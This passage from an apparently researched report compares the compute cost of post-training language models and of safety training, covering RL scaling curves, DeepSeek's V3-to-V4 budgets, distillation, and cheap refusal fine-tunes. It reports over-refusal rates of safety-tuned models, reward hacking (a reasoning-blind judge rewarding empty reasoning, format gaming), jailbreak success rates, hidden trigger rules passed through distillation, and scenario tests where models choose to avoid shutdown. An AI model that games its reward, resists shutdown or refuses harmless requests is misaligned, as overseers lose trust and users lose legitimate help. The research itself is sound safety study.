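RL can cost far less than SFT. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes a model for English and eight Indian languages that Gnani.AI built on an Nvidia model, also with about 30 billion parameters. The released RL run took 763 GPU-hours on H200 chips, while SFT took about 17,205. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $1,500 for RL and $34,000 for SFT.

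RL used a small share of the compute because the run was short and SFT was huge. Each of the 40 RL steps took about 19 GPU-hours, compared with 4 per step in the larger Cantonese model's longer run. The final SFT dataset had about 15 million examples, 200 times as many as the Cantonese team's. The figures cover only the successful run, not the discarded runs, trials and unreleased versions involved in finding it.

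The run rewarded mathematics, structured output, the use of workplace tools and multiple-choice answers. None of these tasks concerned safety, so this was mainly capability training. Accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 51.0% to 85.8%, but Raj and colleagues attribute 94% of the gain to the model putting its final answer in the boxed format that the grader required.

The rewards did not require an answer in the user's language, and English answers scored higher on average. After RL, the share of reading questions in Indian languages that the model answered in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%. Its score on one such test, XQuAD-Indic, fell from 36.5 to 17.2. An unreleased version reached 50.4 after training with a language reward and several other changes.

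More compute alone would not have prevented this failure, because the reward favoured the wrong behaviour. In another experiment, the company used an AI judge that could not see the model's reasoning and added a bonus for short reasoning. The average length of the reasoning fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's scores improved. Tuning RL well therefore depends on noticing what the reward leaves out. A corrected reward can take little compute to calculate. In the Cantonese team's arithmetic step, calculating all the rewards, including the language check, took about 11 seconds per model. But a developer still needs good tests to find the problem and compute for another run.

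### A curve for performance and compute

Khatri and colleagues studied RL on mathematics problems, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model. As it trained, they measured its pass rate, the share of correct answers on 1,000 problems kept out of training. They then fitted a curve to the pass rate R after C GPU-hours:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling the pass rate approaches as compute increases. M is the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

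For the standard ScaleRL run, A was 0.61, M was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. With these values, the model would make half of its possible gain in 2,542 GPU-hours, 79% with twice that compute and 93% with four times. Most of the gain comes early, which helps teams that want a better model but do not need the best possible one.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first half of a run of 100,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the second half. According to the curve, the last 50,000 GPU-hours contributed only about 5% of the total gain. A power law, the type of curve that researchers usually fit to pretraining, was much less accurate. Fitted to the same first half, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the actual pass rate levelled off near 65%.

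Starting from a larger model was a better use of compute than training a small one for longer. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the RL compute. A team that can fit a larger open-weight model in memory may therefore need less RL to reach the same result.

### Methods that fall behind later

A method can learn quickly but have a low ceiling. In one comparison, the researchers let the model write answers of up to about 14,000 or 32,000 tokens. The longer limit slowed early progress, raising M from 2,542 to 11,272 hours, but it lifted the ceiling from 0.610 to 0.645. The fitted curves give these pass rates if both runs start at 30%:

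| GPU-hours | Shorter limit | Longer limit |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 52% | 34% |
| 16,000 | 60% | 53% |
| 50,000 | 61% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 61% | 64% |

*Calculated from the published parameters. The starting rate is an assumption for illustration.*

A team with 16,000 GPU-hours, more than six times the Cantonese RL budget, would still choose the shorter limit if it compared final scores. Small batches likewise did better than large ones early in training but worse later. Some methods also become unstable only after long training. A recipe modelled on DeepSeek's use of GRPO did so after 6,000 GPU-hours, as the length limit cut off more and more answers.

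Fitting the curve lets a team predict some reversals without doing the full run, but it still takes a lot of compute. Khatri and colleagues usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because early results were erratic. The larger Cantonese model's longer run ended after 1,223 GPU-hours, on slower chips. To measure random variation, the ScaleRL team did the same run three times, at 16,000 GPU-hours each. The three runs took about 19 times the Cantonese team's total RL compute in GPU-hours, and they showed that estimated ceilings less than 0.02 apart were not reliably different.

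Few teams could have paid for these experiments, but published research of this kind makes good tuning cheaper for everyone because the findings are free to use. In one comparison, calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The researchers also recommend CISPO, a variant of the RL loss that worked about equally well across a range of clipping limits. Under a more common loss, the limit changed the ceiling, so a small team that adopts CISPO has one less setting to tune.

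### Who can test methods at scale

At $2 an hour, 400,000 GPU-hours would cost $800,000, which is probably too low because the study used Nvidia's GB200, a newer and more powerful chip than the H100. Khatri and colleagues write that dependence on such large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community". Several of them had university affiliations but did the work at Meta.

Their remark is about research into which methods scale, and universities can still run RL and propose new methods. In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) at Princeton and the University of California, Davis, worked with models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They added an objective to GRPO that trains a model to pick out which of two similar contexts supports a given answer. With the same number of training examples, the modified method beat ordinary GRPO by an average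 of 2.2 points on five tests of coding and long texts. But because the comparison used only one data budget, it cannot show whether the new objective raises the best performance the model can reach or only helps the model get there sooner.

The same uncertainty applies to safety. The ScaleRL experiments used mathematics and some code, where a program can check the answer. The researchers left AI graders, which use more compute, and tasks with many turns to future work. A developer who wanted to know which way of teaching honesty works best at large budgets would need a similar series of long runs, and would also have to pay for a grader, because no simple program can check whether a model is being honest.

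## DeepSeek from V3 to V4: an open-weight developer takes up expensive post-training

In 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, used about 0.2% of its reported training compute for post-training. A year later it spent more than a tenth as much on post-training as on pretraining. Its papers are therefore a good test of the claim that cost keeps open-weight developers on weaker, offline methods. They also contain enough detail to estimate how little of the new spending went to safety.

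### From 5,000 GPU-hours to 147,000

*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the training of V3, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, at 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800 chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million hours, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At the report's price of $2 an hour, post-training cost $10,000. Even that small budget covered SFT followed by online RL with GRPO.

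The figure is low partly because V3 learned reasoning from an early model in DeepSeek's R1 series, and the 5,000 hours evidently don't include training that model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports the cost of the released R1, which DeepSeek built on the same base model as V3.

| Part of the training | Chips × hours | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 × 198 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
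| Creating SFT data | – | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 512 × 80 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The paper gives the number of chips as 64*8, or 512. It gives the length of the last run as both "about 4 days" and roughly 80 hours. Four full days would add about $16,000, so the total is accurate to within a few percent.

DeepSeek trained the experimental model R1-Zero with RL alone, on problems whose answers a program could check. In each of 10,400 steps, the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 5.3 million answers at about 4 cents each. DeepSeek then used cleaned-up versions of R1-Zero's reasoning as the first training examples for R1.

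The $294,000 covers only the last part of the work. Pretraining the base model had cost $5.3 million, and DeepSeek had also run experiments on a smaller model with other chips. RL on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters did not improve their results on a mathematics competition, and DeepSeek tested and abandoned two other training methods. For the Allen Institute's Olmo 3, all RL work took 12 times as many GPU-hours as the final runs. At the same ratio, R1's RL would have cost about $3.5 million.

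DeepSeek had developed GRPO partly to avoid the compute needed for PPO's score-predicting network. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at the usual setting but nearly caught up after careful tuning. DeepSeek thus kept using online RL while reducing the compute it required.

### V3.2 and the claim about offline methods

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) argues that open models were falling further behind closed ones on hard tasks, in part because their developers put too little compute into post-training. DeepSeek gave V3.2 a post-training budget "exceeding 10% of the pre-training cost". V3.2 is the same size as V3. If that pre-training cost is close to V3's, the budget was at least 266,000 GPU-hours, or $530,000, over 50 times the amount used for V3's post-training.

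Much of this budget went to training separate specialist models with large-scale RL in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. DeepSeek then used these models to generate training examples for the final model. A model trained on those examples did only slightly worse than the specialists, and DeepSeek closed the remaining gap with thousands of further GRPO steps on a mixture of reasoning, tool use and human preferences.

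DeepSeek used online RL for V3, R1, V3.2 and V4, so cost does not confine all open-weight developers to offline methods. But DeepSeek's own diagnosis supports the weaker claim that cost limits how much RL an open-weight developer can do, and so how capable its models become. DeepSeek is also well resourced. It pretrained V3 on 2,048 H800 chips, and R1's two RL runs took almost 60 times as many GPU-hours as all the RL in the Cantonese project. A university group could not get 512 chips for twelve days, whatever the rental price.

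### How much of the RL was for safety

R1's RL data contained 80,000 prompts on mathematics, code, science and logic, 66,000 general ones, and 12,000 on harmlessness. The paper doesn't make clear whether the 12,000 harmlessness prompts are part of the 66,000, but they make up about 8% of all the prompts either way.

Safety training's share of the compute was much smaller. DeepSeek used the general prompts and their reward models only in the last 400 steps of R1's final RL stage. If those steps took as long as the average R1-Zero step, they used about 3,900 GPU-hours. With 8% of the prompts, safety training would have used about 300 GPU-hours, or $600. Even if DeepSeek left out all reasoning prompts during those steps, safety training would have used only about 700 GPU-hours, or 0.5% of the 147,000. These estimates exclude the compute for the safety reward model, which DeepSeek trained on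 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

DeepSeek kept this stage short because it found that more steps with preference-based rewards could lead to reward hacking, not because of the cost. It could train for thousands of steps on reasoning, where a program checks the answer. A richer developer with the same reward models would have had to stop at about the same point, so better reward models would have helped this kind of alignment training more than extra chips.

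DeepSeek tested the safety of both models on 1,120 questions of its own, with GPT-4o as the judge. It then combined the questions with jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to trick a model into complying.

| | V3 | R1 | R1 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 17.6% | 25.2% | 8.5% |
| With jailbreaks | 36.4% | 85.9% | 4.3% |

*Share of answers that the judge marked as unsafe.*

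R1 used the same base model as V3 and 29 times as much post-training compute, yet it was less safe, especially under attack. The two models had almost the same safety score across 50 languages, but on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, V3 scored 67, while R1 scored 58 when the judge read only its final answer and 35 when the judge read its reasoning. DeepSeek attributes R1's low HarmBench score mainly to copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. A long chain of reasoning also gives a model more room to write something harmful.

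The filter in the last column is a separate system on DeepSeek's own service. It checks each message against a list of keywords, then has V3 review the suspicious conversations. It required no additional training of R1, but it doesn't come with the weights. DeepSeek advises others who deploy R1 to build something similar, and those who don't run the model in the middle column.

For V3.2, DeepSeek merged human-preference training with reasoning and tool use in a single RL stage, so the model's 10% budget is an even poorer measure of spending on safety.

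### Merging the specialists in V4

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, the larger of which has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. DeepSeek again began by training specialist models in fields such as mathematics, coding, tool use and instruction following, each with SFT and then GRPO. It then merged more than ten of these specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, which replaced the mixed RL stage of V3.2.

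In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. Off-policy distillation trains the student on answers that the teacher wrote, as DeepSeek had done with V3.2's specialists. On-policy distillation works on the student's own answers:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer in one forward pass and, at each position, gives a probability for every token that could come next.
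3. The developer updates the student so that its own probabilities move closer to the teacher's.

V4's training minimizes a weighted sum over the N teachers:

L = w₁ · KL(π‖E₁) + w₂ · KL(π‖E₂) + … + w_N · KL(π‖E_N)

Here π is the student, E₁ to E_N are the specialists and the weights w reflect their importance. The KL divergence at one position is the sum, over every token v in the vocabulary, of

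π(v) · log( π(v)/E(v) )

Suppose only two tokens are plausible. The student gives each a probability of 50%, while the teacher gives them 90% and 10%. The divergence is 0.51, and it falls to zero as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. Because the formula weights each token by the student's probability, the developer has to measure the divergence on text the student wrote. Training therefore corrects the student in situations its own mistakes lead to, which might never appear in the teacher's answers.

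Many developers simplify the calculation by using only the token the student wrote and treating log(E/π) as its advantage in an ordinary RL update. In the example, this gives +0.59 if the student wrote the first token and −1.61 if it wrote the second. The estimate is correct on average, but individual values vary widely. DeepSeek reports that this often makes training unstable, so it used the whole vocabulary instead.

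That choice takes a lot of memory. With a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, one teacher's probabilities for a 16,000-token answer would fill more than 3 gigabytes. DeepSeek instead stored the output of the teacher's last internal layer and recalculated the probabilities as needed. It also kept the teachers' parameters in central storage and loaded them only on demand, because the teachers, more than ten of them, were too large to fit in the chips' memory together.

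### Why distillation needs fewer rollouts

In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, a whole answer yields at most one bit of information. A teacher model gives feedback on every token, so, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the information grows with the length of the answer. A 10,000-token answer gives the student 10,000 corrections, though many overlap. GRPO gets no training signal from a group of answers that are all wrong, but a student can learn from a single wrong answer because the teacher's probabilities show where the teacher would have continued differently.

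Each rollout takes about as much compute as before. By the counting rules used earlier, generating a token, having a teacher of the same size read it and updating the student take 10N operations, compared with 12N for GRPO with a reward model and a reference model. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested a version with three frozen models in place of a single teacher. A training step took only 20% longer, 1,043 seconds instead of 868, because generating the rollouts took most of the time. Nearly all the reduction in compute must therefore come from needing fewer rollouts.

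*Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba, directly compares the compute used by RL and on-policy distillation. Starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model, RL took 17,920 GPU-hours and distillation took 1,800. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $36,000 and $3,600. Distillation also produced the better model on all six tests. On AIME 2024, the starting model scored 55.0, RL raised this to 67.6 and distillation to 74.4. The share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90.0% after RL but rose to 93.3% after distillation. Apparently, RL made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, whereas distillation also helped it solve new ones.

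Larger savings have been reported, but on weaker evidence. DeepSeek credits on-policy distillation partly to Thinking Machines Lab, which helped popularize the method in 2025. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* cites comparisons in which a variant of the method matched GRPO's reasoning performance with 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less compute. The compute figure also includes savings from shorter texts and smaller batches, so it does not measure the effect of the teacher's corrections alone.

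None of these figures includes the compute used to train the teacher. Alibaba could spread that compute over several small models. DeepSeek still relied on RL when it used distillation, because it had to run GRPO on every specialist before it could begin merging them. V4's pretraining also took about three times as many operations as V3's, by the 6N rule. If DeepSeek kept post-training at 10% of pretraining compute, it would have needed the equivalent of about 800,000 H800 hours for V4's post-training.

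### Learning from another company's model

A developer without a strong model of its own can distill from somebody else's. On-policy distillation requires the teacher's token probabilities, so in practice the teacher's weights must be available. Off-policy distillation needs only the teacher's text.

DeepSeek demonstrated how much compute distillation saves. It trained six open models from the Qwen and Llama families using only supervised fine-tuning on 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1 or its predecessors. For comparison, it trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

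| Training of the 32B Qwen model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| SFT on the R1 examples | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

*Percentage of problems solved in mathematics, science and programming.*

The examples total about 4.3 billion tokens, and DeepSeek trained on them two or three times. By the rules used earlier, that takes 2,000 to 3,000 GPU-hours, or $4,000 to $6,000. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't report GPU-hours for the RL run, but R1-Zero, with a similar number of active parameters and steps, took 101,000 GPU-hours. The distilled model was much better, and it probably cost less than a thirtieth as much, excluding the cost of R1 itself. DeepSeek still concluded that going beyond existing models may require stronger base models and larger RL runs.

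It is unclear whether distillation lets a poorer developer keep up with the leaders. According to an April 2026 analysis by Epoch AI, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI estimates that distillation narrows such a gap severalfold, but the evidence is uneven. Based on the distilled Qwen models' scores on a mathematics test, distillation replaces several orders of magnitude of pretraining compute, while on a science test the saving is only severalfold. Epoch AI suspects that distilled models do particularly well on the kinds of problems found in popular tests and worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require recalling many facts.

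Smaller models also gain less from distillation. The AIME score falls from 72.6 for the 32-billion-parameter model to 55.5 at 7 billion parameters and 28.9 at 1.5 billion. And leading developers can withhold their best models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of training on the outputs of its model Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, more than 20 times the size of the R1 dataset. Companies that want to compete at the frontier probably still have to build their own RL systems, since large-scale trial and error seems necessary for a model to reason well across many kinds of task.

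A small team that only wants an aligned model does not have to close this gap, but it needs a teacher model that behaves well and whose behaviour carries over to the student.

### Whether students inherit safe behaviour

Distilling a skill from a teacher model can also transfer the teacher's leaning on safety. In *Imprinting* (2026), researchers distilled ordinary task skills from two versions of a teacher, one that leaned towards avoiding harm and one that leaned towards accepting it. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, all three students picked up the leaning along with the skill. Students of the harm-avoiding version scored higher on harm avoidance than students of the unmodified teacher, and students of the harm-accepting version scored lower.

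Choosing a strong teacher therefore does not guarantee a safe student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) trained students on several teachers' reasoning about safety and found that the students' safety did not rise in proportion to the teacher's size or capability. A weak teacher could also reduce a student's general usefulness, which fell by about half when a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

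Distillation can also remove safeguards the student already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more willing to comply with harmful requests. The experiments used only LoRA, so the effect may be larger or smaller when a developer trains all of a model's parameters. This result is compatible with the one on leanings, since a student may move towards its teacher's general outlook and still lose specific refusals that no training example covered.

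The models distilled from R1 had little chance to learn such refusals. DeepSeek trained them on 800,000 examples covering mathematics, code, science, logic and a general category that made up 22% of the total, with no RL stage. Before further training, two of these models had about twice the safety error of two Qwen3 models of similar size in Chen and colleagues' tests. The comparison doesn't show how much of that error came from R1, because several of the distilled models started from base models without safety training. But a team that downloaded one for its reasoning skill still had to do most of the safety work.

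The choice of distillation method also affects how well a teacher's safety transfers to a student. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) used a teacher with safety built into its pretraining and an ordinarily pretrained student of the same size, 1.7 billion parameters. On-policy distillation brought the student close to the teacher's resistance to attacks while largely preserving its usefulness. Off-policy distillation did worse, and could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety post-training would. A likely reason is that attacks push the student to produce text the teacher would never write, and only on-policy training includes corrections for such text.

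The teacher's full probabilities also carry traits that its text alone may not. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) gave teachers a hidden rule to refuse whenever a particular trigger appeared. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this rule, but students trained on the teachers' token probabilities could inherit much more. Broad abilities transferred either way, even when the text consisted only of number sequences. When a developer merges specialists as DeepSeek did, both narrow safeguards and narrow faults are therefore more likely to survive.

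Distillation can also be used to make a model safer. In *SafeSteer* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it refused consistently, then used the altered version as the teacher. The teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, which made it useless as an assistant, but the students became safer without learning to refuse harmless requests. Such a teacher requires no compute-intensive RL of its own. It also avoids the problem Chen and colleagues found with GRPO, because a teacher can correct an unsafe answer even when the student never writes a safe one.

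A developer using V4's method could thus add a safety teacher with some extra rollouts. The example specialist fields in *DeepSeek-V4* do not include safety. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out that evaluations of distilled models check whether the teacher's skills carried over but generally leave out its safety traits, so the usual tests would not show whether the student had lost them. A team that saves tens of thousands of dollars by distilling instead of running RL should spend some of the savings on testing for those traits.

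## Safety training priced separately: from a single GPU to changes in pretraining

DeepSeek probably spent between $600 and $1,400 on R1's safety training, but that is an estimated share of a bill that went mostly to reasoning training. Researchers who train models only for safety can report the cost directly. It ranges from a few dollars to tens of thousands, depending on what the model has to learn and at which stage of training.

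### Refusals for a few dollars

Teaching an existing model to refuse harmful requests costs the least. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) aligned a 7-billion-parameter model in about 15 hours on one A6000, a chip with 48 gigabytes of memory. At the $2 an hour used above for an H100, that would cost $30, and an A6000 is much cheaper than an H100.

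Their method makes a model as helpful as possible while requiring its average safety score to rise by a chosen margin. The usual approach rewards helpfulness plus λ times safety, and adjusts λ during training until the model just meets the requirement. Every adjustment needs new answers and more training. Huang and colleagues find λ before training starts, by minimizing

D(λ) = β · log( average of exp( (r(y) + λ·h(y)) / β ) )

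Here r is the helpfulness score of an answer y, and h is its safety score minus the required level. The average runs over the starting model's answers to a prompt, and D is then averaged over prompts. This is the β·log Z from the derivation of DPO. It is the best result any policy can reach for a given reward, and a sample of answers gives a good estimate of it. Huang and colleagues used 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, then ran DPO once with the λ they had found. In six of eight runs, the predicted safety gain fell within the 95% confidence interval of the measured gain, and in the other two the model was safer than predicted. A larger margin made the model less helpful. The price excludes the reward and safety models, which they downloaded.

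Newer methods for reasoning models need even less compute. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) trained models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 1,000 examples of reasoning about harmful requests. Training an 8-billion-parameter model took 45 minutes on eight small GPUs, or 6 GPU-hours, and cost at most $12. The model's share of safe answers rose from 55.7% to 94.6%, while its average score on reasoning tests fell from 56.3 to 55.2.

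Generating the training examples took more compute than training on them. Wang and colleagues collected 530,000 harmful instructions and removed near-duplicates, which left 41,000. R1 wrote reasoning and an answer for each, based on a written safety policy, and GPT-4o graded the responses. Only 2,368 got full marks, and the researchers cut these to a varied set of 1,000. If the rejected answers were as long as the ones they kept, writing all 41,000 took about 13 times as many operations as training the 8-billion-parameter model on the final 1,000. A team that downloads the final set doesn't have to generate the examples itself.

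*R1-ACT* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines why so few examples are enough. The researchers gave reasoning models 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests, and the models told them apart about as well as ordinary chat models did. Yet a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 complied with 80% of the harmful requests in two standard collections. Instructing the model to judge each request before answering cut this to 55% without any training. The researchers concluded that the models can already recognize harmful requests but fail to use that ability while reasoning.

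They therefore wrote 1,000 short examples whose reasoning starts with a restatement of the problem and a one-sentence judgment of whether it is harmful. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on these examples took 90 minutes on one A6000 GPU and cost about $3. SafeChain, an earlier dataset, contains roughly 250 times as much text.

### The loss of reasoning

*Safety Tax* (2025) describes a trade-off that these prices leave out. Training a model to reason makes it less safe, and later safety training restores the safety but weakens the reasoning. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of reasoning ability for three safety datasets of about 1,000 examples each, including the two above. The third, DirectRefusal, pairs harmful requests with a short fixed line of reasoning and a refusal.

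| Safety data | Safe answers | Reasoning score | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning score with reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3% | 57.8 | 0% | – |
| DirectRefusal | 99.5% | 18.5 | 50.2% | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 | 98.4% | 40.7 | 50.8% | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 98.4% | 21.1 | 18.8% | 42.3 |

*A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The harmless requests superficially resemble harmful ones.*

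Training on STAR-1 lowered this model's reasoning score by 17 points, compared with an average drop of about one point in Wang and colleagues' own tests. Xie and colleagues started from a different model and used a learning rate five times as high, and either could explain much of the difference. The training run costs a few dollars in both cases, but finding settings that preserve the model's reasoning takes more runs, each followed by a set of reasoning tests.

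The last column shows a partial remedy. Other models wrote the reasoning in these datasets, so training on it shifts the target model away from its own style. Xie and colleagues had the target model reword each example first, and kept the original when the new version was rambling or included comments on the task. Rewording a thousand short texts adds little to the total cost. Safety stayed above 96% on average. In a test with 600 examples, accuracy on mathematics problems after training rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the reworded share went from zero to 100%.

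They also trained with only ten examples. The share of safe answers still reached 88% to 98%, but the models refused between 48% and 70% of harmless requests. The ten examples from R1-ACT were all harmful, and the model trained on them refused 56% of harmless requests, three times as many as with the full set, which also includes harmless examples. A handful of examples can teach a model to refuse, but teaching it when to refuse takes more varied data. Even with the full R1-ACT set, 40% of answers on a fourth safety test were harmful, down from 55%.

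### Safe reasoning as well as safe answers

Some researchers conclude that imitation is the wrong way to train models for safety. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that SFT gave reasoning models unstable safety gains and weaker reasoning, while RL improved both. RL costs more, but it can target several specific behaviors at once, as *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The researchers warmed up each model with SFT on 100 examples, then ran GRPO with GPT-4o as the grader. GPT-4o scored separately whether the model recognized the danger while reasoning, kept both its reasoning and its answer free of harmful content, made the two agree, and offered a useful alternative.

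| Training | Safe answers to plain harmful requests | Reasoning identifies the danger | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 24.6% | 65.5 |
| STAR-1 | 99.0% | 45.4% | 61.5 |
| GRPO with a single safety score | 92.0% | 27.3% | 61.8 |
| SAVeR² | 99.0% | 77.9% | 64.8 |

*A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. General ability is an average over tests of mathematics, code and knowledge.*

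SAVeR² did no better than the $12 fine-tune on plain harmful requests, but its reasoning was safer. That advantage seems to have come from the detailed rewards, since GRPO with one overall score (third row) did worse than STAR-1 on both measures. Safe reasoning matters because a model can work out the harmful details in its reasoning and then refuse in its final answer.

To protect general ability, Sun and colleagues trained on mathematics, code and other reasoning tasks at the same time. Each kind of data yields its own gradient. If the safety gradient s points partly against the reasoning gradient g, so that their dot product s·g is negative, the method replaces s with

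s − ( s·g / |g|² ) · g

With two parameters, if the reasoning gradient is g = (1, 0) and the safety gradient is s = (−1, 2), the corrected safety update is (0, 2). The correction removes the part of the safety gradient that would undo the reasoning update and keeps the part that doesn't affect reasoning. This separation is exact only for very small steps. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 93.1 on a mathematics test with the correction and 90.6 without it. The method also adds some capability training to the compute needed for safety, since the reasoning gradient needs its own prompts, answers and checks.

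Sun and colleagues trained the smaller models, which had up to 14 billion parameters, for at most 160 steps on eight H200 chips. They also trained the full 671-billion-parameter R1 for 500 steps on 1,024 Huawei Ascend chips. After training, R1 identified the danger in its reasoning in 73% of cases, up from 38%, while the share of safe answers rose only from 94.6% to 98.8%. At the pace of DeepSeek's R1-Zero run, 500 steps would take about 4,900 H800 hours and cost just under $10,000. This estimate excludes GPT-4o's fees, and the true figure could differ a lot because the chips, software and answer lengths were different. As with R1 itself, a university would have more trouble getting the chips than the money.

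SAVeR² still refused too often, turning down 22% of harmless requests, compared with under 5% for the untrained model, 35% for STAR-1 and 49% for R1-ACT. Without its extra training on harmless prompts, SAVeR² refused 48%.

### Changing what the model reads in pretraining

Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a great deal of text about artificial intelligence, much of it about machines that deceive or seize power. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether such text shapes a model's behaviour. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. In one version, about 1% of the tokens were synthetic documents, such as news articles, stories and lecture transcripts, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts as its developers would want.

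The test used 4,174 scenarios, each with an aligned option and a tempting misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown. On scenarios that the added documents covered, the ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. On scenarios with no matching documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Filtering out text about AI lowered the 45% rate only to 31%. After identical SFT and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% for the ordinary model and 9% for the model with the added documents. The safety examples in that post-training mostly concerned misuse by people, so post-training aimed at deception and power-seeking might have narrowed the gap.

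*Alignment Pretraining* puts each run at about 20,000 H100 hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. That is the price of training the entire model, and the synthetic documents account for only about 200 of those hours.

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution, a list of values for the assistant. They then had another model add first-person comments in the assistant's voice to about 10% of the pretraining documents, judging the content by those values. The comments average 53 tokens and make up 0.55% of the training mixture. Post-training on conversations in the same voice then teaches the model that it is the author of such comments. Much of the benefit disappeared when the post-training data did not match that voice.

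| | *Alignment Pretraining* | *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pretraining run | 20,000 | 7,900 |
| Training on the added text | 200 | 43 |
| Producing the added text | 1,000 | 230 |

*H100 hours. All figures except the first are estimates.*

The training estimates assume that both projects used their chips equally well. For the synthetic documents, the table assumes that a 32-billion-parameter model wrote all 5.5 billion tokens at 10% of a chip's peak speed. For the comments, most of the compute goes to reading, because the commenting model has to process the document up to each comment. Producing the text thus costs about five times as much as training on it in both cases. Altogether, the methods add 3% to 6% to the price of pretraining, or about $550 to $2,400 for models of this size.

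Adding the text late would make it affordable for teams that start from someone else's base model. Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on another 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. At the speed of their main run, that takes about 36 GPU-hours, or $73. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for a model that saw the documents throughout pretraining. They have released the documents, so other teams don't need to write their own.

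Minder and colleagues found that, in their 3-billion-parameter models, comments added only at the end of pretraining gave at least as much resistance to jailbreaks as comments added from the start. But the late comments hardly changed how well the models followed the constitution, and they did not improve the models' choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data. Models with comments from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while all the other models favoured learning and creativity. In the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 points for a smaller model trained on 100 billion tokens and 19 points for the larger one trained on 500 billion.

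The two projects may disagree because they used different tests. Tice and colleagues' documents show an AI making the kind of choice that appears in the test, whereas the comments never mention the dilemmas. If Minder and colleagues are right, giving a model values that carry over to unfamiliar situations costs little for a company that is already pretraining one, but a great deal for everyone else. A team that downloads a base model would have to repeat the pretraining, which takes over a million GPU-hours for a model like the larger Olmo 3.

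The evidence is still thin because the models are small, the tests of values and misalignment are multiple-choice, and neither project used the kind of RL that reasoning models now receive. Tice and colleagues' models also lost 2 to 4 points on general tests, but the team could not afford to repeat the runs to see how much of that was chance.

### Safety for models that act

An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, and it can cause harm even when no one asks it to. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, gives the example of a user with a full disk who asks an agent to delete as many files as possible. Refusing is unhelpful, but deleting something important is worse, so a good agent looks at the files and checks with the user first.

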